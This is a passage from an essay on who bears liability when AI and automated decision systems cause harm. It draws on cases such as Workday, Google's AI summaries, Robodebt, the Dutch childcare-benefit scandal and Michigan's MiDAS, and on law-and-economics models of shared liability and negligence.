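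The most difficult objection to the agency theory is that an agent, in the ordinary legal sense, acts under someone else's control, and employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise them as they run. Chang, who defends the theory, answers that employers keep a right of control because they can end the contract, switch off features, audit the results or overrule a recommendation. This is the least convincing part of the defence. Almost every customer of a software company can cancel or change the settings, so by this standard nearly every supplier would satisfy the control requirement.

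Chang therefore proposes a different limit on liability, based on how much the product's output weighs in the decision. Under this test, a company whose software rejects people before any recruiter sees them is an agent, while one that supplies a searchable list of candidates is not, because it decides nothing. For products that only recommend, the answer depends on whether recruiters really consider the recommendation or almost always accept it. Chang suggests that plaintiffs could use a supplier's advertising as evidence, such as a promise to cut screening time by a stated percentage.

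This test makes sense, but a supplier may not know how its customers behave. If one employer reads every application and another accepts every score, the supplier would be an agent of only the second, even though both use the same software. Suppliers could respond by requiring proper review in their contracts and checking that it happens, which would help applicants, or they could include the requirement without checking.

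Suppliers may also object that such liability would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies have operated under it for decades and that suppliers and customers can divide the cost by contract. In October 2025, California adopted rules that define an agent to include anyone who exercises an employer's traditional function through an automated system. The agreement between these rules, Lin's orders and the plaintiffs' complaint is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang, who considers it strong, suggests, because the rules and the current complaint both came after Lin's 2024 order and may have drawn on it.

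The theory wouldn't directly help a tenant refused housing benefit, because it rests on the definition of an employer. The closest equivalent is Colorado's division of fault between developers and deployers for discrimination, but no court has applied it yet. The theory also covers only the company to which an employer hands the decision. Chang would exclude someone who only publishes a model that an employer then runs itself, and the same reasoning would probably exclude a developer that sells a vendor general access to its model.

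### When the developer speaks to the public itself

In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows above its search results. Google both built and ran the system, so the court didn't have to divide liability between a developer and an institution. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

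Schneier thinks the ruling, if it stands, could be devastating for the feature. He cites tests in which about 10% of summaries contained mistakes and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. He counts one summary for every search, so the true number is lower, and most mistakes harm nobody. But one summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and his lawsuit in Ontario is still open.

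A court in the US state of Georgia decided a similar question the other way. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about a radio host, who sued for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, and noted that the journalist had recognised the falsehood within about an hour and a half. Chang concludes that the journalist remained the decision-maker, since he chose the question and judged the answer. The two cases arose under different laws. They also involved different kinds of reader, which would matter to an institution, because a journalist investigating a story expects to verify what he reads, while someone who looks up a name on Google may not.

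American states have brought claims on behalf of the public. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI points to its protections for young users. No court has yet decided these claims, which concern a product that OpenAI offers directly to the public.

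### Robodebt

The largest sums in these cases come from governments that automated benefits decisions themselves. From 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. Recipients then had to prove they didn't owe money, sometimes with payslips from years before.

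The government defended the scheme, known as Robodebt, until November 2019, when it conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It repaid that money and cancelled the remaining debts. The settlement added A$112 million, which would be under A$300 each if divided equally among the people who had paid. In September 2025, after new evidence emerged, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

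In 2023 a royal commission, which has the power to summon witnesses, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned about averaging before it began. The public service commission later found that 12 current and former officials, including two heads of department, had breached the code of conduct. Sanctions such as reprimands, fines and demotions could apply only to those still working for the government. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

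### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. It often demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a statistical model helped select applications for checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model was only part of the problem, because officials chose the harsh recoveries and the country's highest administrative court upheld them until 2019.

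*Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election that followed and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax administration. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, so the cost to taxpayers runs into billions. The data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality and €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which in effect moved money from one public body to another.

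### Michigan's MiDAS and its contractors

MiDAS is the closest of these systems to the county's arrangement because outside companies built it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it from October 2013 to find fraud and, for almost two years, let it decide many cases with no human involved. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings over weeks in which they hadn't worked. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as an admission. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

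About 40,000 people were falsely accused. When the agency reviewed 22,427 of the findings the computer had made alone, 93% were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled that case for $20 million.

Claimants also sued individual officials in federal court, along with the contractors FAST Enterprises, SAS Institute and CSG Government Solutions. In 2019 an appeals court let a claim against the officials continue, ruling that people have a right to notice and a hearing before the state takes their money. No known judgment has made the officials or the contractors pay. Michigan's taxpayers, including the people MiDAS had accused, covered the refunds and the settlement.

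### What carries over from older systems

Robodebt and MiDAS mainly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch model was an older statistical one. None of them was a language model that reads documents and drafts a recommendation. The benefit office could still fail in the same ways, by misjudging irregular incomes, as averaging did, or by treating a document that failed to upload as proof that the tenant doesn't have it.

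From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and it kept using the method on everyone else. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege something similar about its late payments. A county would repeat this on a smaller scale if it corrected each refusal a tenant appealed without checking who else was affected.

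Repairing the damage may be harder with a language model. The Australian government could identify the debts that relied on unlawful averaging and refund them together. The county could do the same with an outdated rent limit. But if a model misreads one bank statement in fifty for no obvious reason, officials have no rule for identifying the people affected, and somebody has to decide the files again.

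### Who answered and who paid

| Case | Who built it | Who used it | Who has answered | Who has paid | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Not named | Air Canada | Air Canada | Air Canada, C$812.02 | Final |
| Invented citations | OpenAI and others | Lawyers | Lawyers | Lawyers, up to about $110,000 in a case | Mostly decided |
| nH Predict | naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth | UnitedHealth, which disputes its use | Nobody yet | Patients, for their own care | Before trial |
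| Workday | Workday | Employers | Nobody yet | Nobody | Before trial |
| Google's summaries | Google | Google | Google | Unclear | May not be final |
| States against OpenAI | OpenAI | The public | Nobody yet | Nobody | Just filed |
| Robodebt | Australian government | Australian government | The government and 12 officials | Taxpayers, over A$1.3 billion in repayments and agreed settlements | Inquiry complete |
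| Dutch childcare benefits | Tax administration | Tax administration | The cabinet, which resigned | Taxpayers, billions of euros | Compensation continues |
| MiDAS | FAST, SAS and CSG | Michigan | Michigan | Taxpayers, about $41 million | Settled |

In every case here where a separate company built the system and someone has paid, the money came from the institution or professional who dealt with the injured person. No final judgment here makes a supplier pay for a customer's decision. This may be partly because people sue the organization they know, as a passenger knows the airline but not the company behind its chatbot. Institutions may also have recovered money from suppliers privately. Workday's case could change the pattern, but so far it has established only that suppliers can be sued.

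Nobody answered for some of the harm. Passengers who believed the same chatbot and never complained got nothing from Moffatt's victory. At the Robodebt commission, two mothers spoke about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and a refund can't make up for their deaths. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case against UnitedHealth, died before any court had considered whether the insurer owed him more care.

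## Deciding where responsibility should lie

Institutions and professionals have so far been held responsible when automated decisions went wrong, while their suppliers mostly have not. There are three main views on whether this is a good arrangement.

### Three positions

One answer is that the institution should be responsible because it chose how to use the product. A county that runs housing applications through an AI product, for example, decides how much time each review gets and knows which applicants it refused. Developers take this position in their standard terms, which leave customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) partly supports this view. Users understand best how they will use a system and what happens if it fails, but they may not know about limitations found further up the supply chain.

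An institution that must pay for harm caused by an AI's advice has a reason to check that advice. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who can verify an AI's advice at some cost. If the expert pays for any harm, she checks exactly as much as she should. If the developer pays, she may follow the advice partly because doing so shifts liability to the developer.

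Others would place the duty on the developer because it has the information and the resources. In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) argues that liability should fall on whoever can best observe, evaluate and govern an algorithm's risks at scale. Signs of such a party include control over the training data, the model's architecture and the monitoring. A loan officer has none of this control, but is the person everyone sees when something goes wrong. The law professor David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI (cited in *Acting with AI*, 2026). Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

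Some supporters of this position prefer negligence, under which a party pays only if it was careless. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, for companies that develop and release general models. An article in Lawfare favours negligence because it requires courts to examine what the people who built and managed the system did, whereas strict liability lets those people dissociate themselves from the harm.

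The remaining option is to share responsibility among the parties in the chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that a rule shields from the consequences will invest too little in prevention. At present, the person who approves the last step faces consequences, while the designer of the component that retrieved the wrong document does not. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes basing each party's share on what it did, so a customer that removed a model's safeguards would bear more responsibility and the developer less.

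Some ways of sharing a loss lead to worse results than giving all of it to one party, even though sharing seems like the obvious compromise. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with cars, factories and landfills in mind.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) is one of the founding works of this field. Calabresi thought that, apart from doing justice, the law of compensation should minimise the total cost of accidents, including the costs of prevention, insurance and administration (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). Some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent, so the best number of accidents is rarely zero. The loss should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to act, and nobody else wastes money on duplicate precautions.

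Suppose the product fails to mention missing documents. Caseworkers could compare every tenant's uploads with the files the product opened. At one minute per application, this would take about 830 hours a year and cost the county about $42,000, or $1.7 million across the vendor's forty counties. The vendor could probably write an automatic check in a few weeks and give it to all of them. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI* makes the same point more generally, that one central design change often spares every user from having to be constantly careful. The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a malicious user can adapt to the change, and refraining from malice takes very little effort.

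The answer changes with the failure.

| Failure in the benefit office | Probably the cheapest party to prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The product ignores a missing file | Vendor | One automatic check for all customers |
| The model often misreads irregular incomes | Developer, if the fault is in the model | Retraining, once customers report the pattern |
| The product uses last year's rent limits | Vendor | Loading the limits and confirming the date |
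| Caseworkers have two minutes per refusal | County | Changing the workload |
| The fraud team borrows the product | County | Refusing the login |

Always holding the same party responsible would be wrong for some of these rows. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* also varies who is responsible, but by type of harm. Logue would have companies pay for certain physical injuries from AI without proof of fault, through a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. For financial and legal AI, however, Logue thinks the developer or the adviser may be the cheapest cost avoider for negligent advice.

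Calabresi's test requires someone to identify the cheapest cost avoider, which is hard when the evidence is spread across three companies. Segal objects that the test also tends to pick the wrong party. For example, a caseworker who could have prevented a refusal by opening one more document looks like the cheapest cost avoider in that case, but she can't repair a system fault that may affect thousands of files. Segal's alternative has a similar difficulty in the benefit office, because the developer controls the training and the vendor controls much of the monitoring, but only the county can find out which refusals were wrong.

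### Why splitting a loss weakens care

Often, both parties can do something useful. Let *x* be what the developer spends on care and *y* what the institution spends. The probability of harm, *p*, falls as either of them spends more, and *H* is the size of the harm. Society wants to minimise

total cost = *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *H*

Each party should keep spending until its last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. But if the developer bears only half of the loss, it minimises its own spending plus half the expected loss, *x* + ½ × *p*(*x*, *y*) × *H*. It stops when its last dollar prevents two dollars of loss, because it would have borne only one of them. The institution bears the other half and also stops too early.

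Suppose a safeguard costs $400,000 and would prevent an expected loss of $600,000. Buying it would leave society $200,000 better off. Now suppose that two parties each bear half of the loss and either could install the safeguard. Neither buys it, because each would have to spend $400,000 to save itself $300,000.

Guttel, Procaccia and Winter show in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, using a similar example of two factories beside a lake, that shared liability can also produce too much care. Suppose the $600,000 loss disappears only if the developer and the county each spend $400,000. Prevention now costs $800,000, which is more than the loss. But if the developer has already spent its $400,000 and so escapes liability, the county faces the whole $600,000. It spends $400,000 to avoid that, and together they waste $200,000.

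The number of customers matters a great deal for a general model. If a $400,000 repair to the model prevented a $600,000 loss in each of forty counties, it would prevent $24 million in losses. The developer would make the repair even if it bore only 2% of those losses, or $480,000. This is probably the best economic argument for giving developers some liability, and it doesn't require giving them all of it. A county's own precautions help only that county, so splitting the loss weakens its incentives much more than the developer's.

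### How negligence law repairs the incentives

A negligence rule replaces the fixed split with a standard of care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. The $400,000 safeguard costs less than that, so a developer that didn't buy it would be negligent. If the county had been careful, the developer would owe the full $600,000, so it would rather buy the safeguard.

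*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) shows that this works for two parties who harm a third, if the court sets the standard correctly and can make either negligent party pay everything. When one party is careful, the other does best by being careful too. They can't both gain from being careless, because together they would pay for all the additional harm. If a negligent party instead pays only a fixed fraction, it can again gain from being careless. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) notes that Colorado's new rule for discrimination divides liability by relative fault. That rule could avoid this problem if courts assigned no fault to a careful party.

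Negligence law can leave an activity profitable even when it does more harm than good. Schäfer and Schönenberger imagine an activity that is worth 100 to the party doing it, requires 80 in precautions and still causes 30 in harm. Society is worse off by 10, but a careful party pays only the 80 and keeps a profit of 20. A vendor that met every standard could therefore keep selling a benefits product that did more harm than good. Someone also has to bear the loss that remains when everybody was careful, and *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) treats who that should be as a separate choice for policy makers. In the benefit office, tenants bear that loss unless the county looks for its own mistakes.

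### When nobody can see the care, or a party can't pay

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) points out that to apply a negligence rule, a court has to work out how much care each party should have taken and how much it took. Under strict liability, the court needs to observe only the harm. Details of how a developer manages risk are often not public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices. The county's care can be just as hard to judge from its review logs.

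De Chiara and colleagues show that if customers can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, the developer can't charge more for that investment. If only the customer is liable, the developer therefore invests nothing beyond the technology already available. Making the developer liable restores its reason to invest, but often leaves the customer with less reason to check. Customer liability makes sense only while human checking is essential, and developer liability works better once models are accurate enough to be used without it.

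In this analysis, better checking can also make the model worse. If the developer is liable and the customer catches a share *m* of the model's errors, the developer's incentive to improve accuracy falls to 1 − *m* of what it would otherwise be. If caseworkers catch 40% of the errors, for example, the incentive falls to 60%.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) also finds side effects. It models a rule that makes physicians liable when they rely on a tool that performs unequally and then treat a disadvantaged patient inappropriately. The AI firm changes its design in response, and disadvantaged patients can end up with less access to AI. As liability rises, physicians may use the tool too much, then too little, then too much again. These results are theoretical, and neither model has been fitted to an actual benefits office or hospital, but they are a reason to doubt that more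 liability always means more care.

Courts can shift the burden of proof so that it matters less when outsiders can't see how much care was taken. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a rebuttable presumption that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The defendant, who has the records, would then have to show otherwise. *Acting with AI* similarly warns that missing evidence isn't neutral when the developer or the institution controlled the logs.

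Most victims also never claim. If an injurer pays for only a fraction of the harm it causes, Shavell proposes dividing the damages by that fraction. If each wrongful refusal cost a tenant $1,500 and only one in ten wrongly refused tenants appealed and won, the county would have to pay $15,000 per successful appeal to cover the full harm. A county is unlikely to agree to that, and rechecking a random sample of refusals would find the other tenants more directly.

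Liability also has little effect on a party that can't pay. If the vendor has $1 million and a fault could cost $16 million, it has no financial reason to care about the last $15 million. A contractual cap on liability has the same effect on a company with plenty of money. Making the remaining party pay for everything can help, because it then takes account of the whole harm. But Kornhauser and Revesz find that if that party has limited assets too, the larger burden may lead it to behave as if it were already bankrupt.

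### When weak rules make safety worse

Legislators can require precautions instead of waiting for lawsuits, but they still have to choose whom to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's system for one field. In the benefits example, the specialist would be the vendor rather than the county.

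The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each company pays the square of the safety it adds, so every additional step costs more than the one before. The two companies share the revenue, which equals the final level of safety. The results below follow from the paper's equations if the split is equal.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
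|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than the 0.50 the companies would reach without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even without help. The specialist's half of the revenue just covers the cost of doing so alone, so it stays in business. The developer therefore contributes nothing to safety and earns more than before.

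Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. To backfire, the rule must apply only to the specialist and require less safety than the companies would provide without regulation. A stricter minimum can't backfire in this way, although in the table it leaves the specialist with no profit. With suitable rules on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation, when neither could trust the other to make the extra effort voluntarily.

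The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, and the game assumes that safer products bring in more money, but a county that can't see its wrongful refusals won't pay extra to avoid them. The result is still relevant to laws that impose modest duties on vendors and none on the company that trained the AI model. It offers less guidance on institutions, because the game doesn't include a hospital or benefit office that decides how to use the product.

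### The factory-gate fallacy

Engineers often approach the question by comparing AI with other industries. A 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner looks at nine industries that place safety duties on operators as well as manufacturers. It calls the belief that safety is complete once a model leaves its developer the "factory-gate fallacy". Boeing and Airbus build aircraft, but airlines must run their own safety management. American bank regulators have expected banks to validate the models they buy. Hospitals watch for harm from medical devices because the manufacturer can't see their patients.

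The essay explains this pattern partly with the work of safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who described how organisations under pressure to save money drift towards unsafe practices without anyone deciding to. In the benefit office, a ten-minute review might be cut to five minutes during a busy month and stay that way, and only someone inside the office is likely to notice.

Developers have the specialists and the access to a model's internals, but the essay argues that only some safety work, such as research on how a model computes its answers, needs that access. It also argues that institutions would not duplicate the developer's work, because the developer never sees their data or staff, and that regulation won't replace local expertise, because a regulator can demand a safe result but isn't present when the system runs. However, the essay accepts that the developer's controls have to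 be decisive for mass-casualty risks such as help with biological weapons, because no hospital or county could repair the damage afterwards.

This is a convincing case for expertise in institutions, but it doesn't show that institutions should bear the whole loss. Aircraft manufacturers must still get their designs certified and can be liable for defects. When Boeing failed to tell pilots about important differences in the 737 MAX-8, no airline could have made up for that with better safety management. The comparison with other industries therefore supports shared duties.

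The comparison is also imperfect for general-purpose models. An aircraft has a defined purpose and comes with operating limits, so an airline knows what the manufacturer tested. A general model may draft letters in one office and assess tenants in another, and its developer can't test it for every use. The same model can fail in banks, hospitals and benefit offices at once. Airlines have engineers and licensed pilots, but the organisations deploying AI are often smaller and less technically capable than its developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes. Banking has not settled the matter for these models, since the American guidance of April 2026 excludes generative AI.

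Institutions need some expertise, but deciding how much is harder. The essay suggests scaling it to the number of people a system reaches, so that a system reaching fewer than a thousand people a week would need only one part-time owner with the authority to stop it. The county's office handles about 960 applications a week and falls just under that limit, although a tenant can lose her home because of a mistake. The expertise required should also depend on how serious each decision is.

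### Paying and explaining

All these economic models are about who bears a cost, so they allow an arrangement in which the developer pays for every wrongful refusal and nobody tells the tenants why it happened. A public authority can't meet its obligations that way, because the people it has power over can't apply to a competitor. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments, and held that the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence. The case concerned people who already received benefits, so the Constitution's guarantees to new applicants are less certain. The argument for giving them reasons is much the same, though, because without reasons a tenant can't tell whether to appeal or what to correct.

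The county can therefore pass the financial costs on to the vendor, but it must still explain its housing benefit decisions itself. The vendor may owe the county evidence about the product, but it has no authority to decide who is entitled to the benefit and can't justify such a decision on the county's behalf.

A private company generally owes fewer explanations than a public authority, though statutes on credit, employment or automated decisions may require some. For a bank or an employer, the question of who pays may matter relatively more.

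### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave nobody morally responsible for what they do. People are usually responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about it and can control it. If a machine changes its behaviour through learning, its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict what it will do next, and blaming them would be unfair. Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". It differs from the problem of many hands, in which responsible people exist but are hard to identify.

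The usual reply is that people chose to use the unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice. At the benefit office, for example, nobody can predict which tenant's case the product will get wrong, but the local test showed that it wrongly recommends refusing about 4% of eligible applicants. The head of benefits knew this when she approved it. She can explain why she thought the risk acceptable, what review she set up, and when she would stop using the product.

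This reply is strongest if the institution had a real choice and enough information. It is weaker if the developer concealed a fault, or if an employee had to use a tool that her managers had chosen. In those cases, someone is still responsible, but responsibility moves to the people who concealed the fault or imposed the tool.

Matthias's argument is stronger when neither the developer nor the county could reasonably have discovered a fault. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the first refusals it causes, but the county still owes those tenants their benefit and an explanation. Once someone has reported the fault, whoever leaves the product running is responsible for the refusals that follow.
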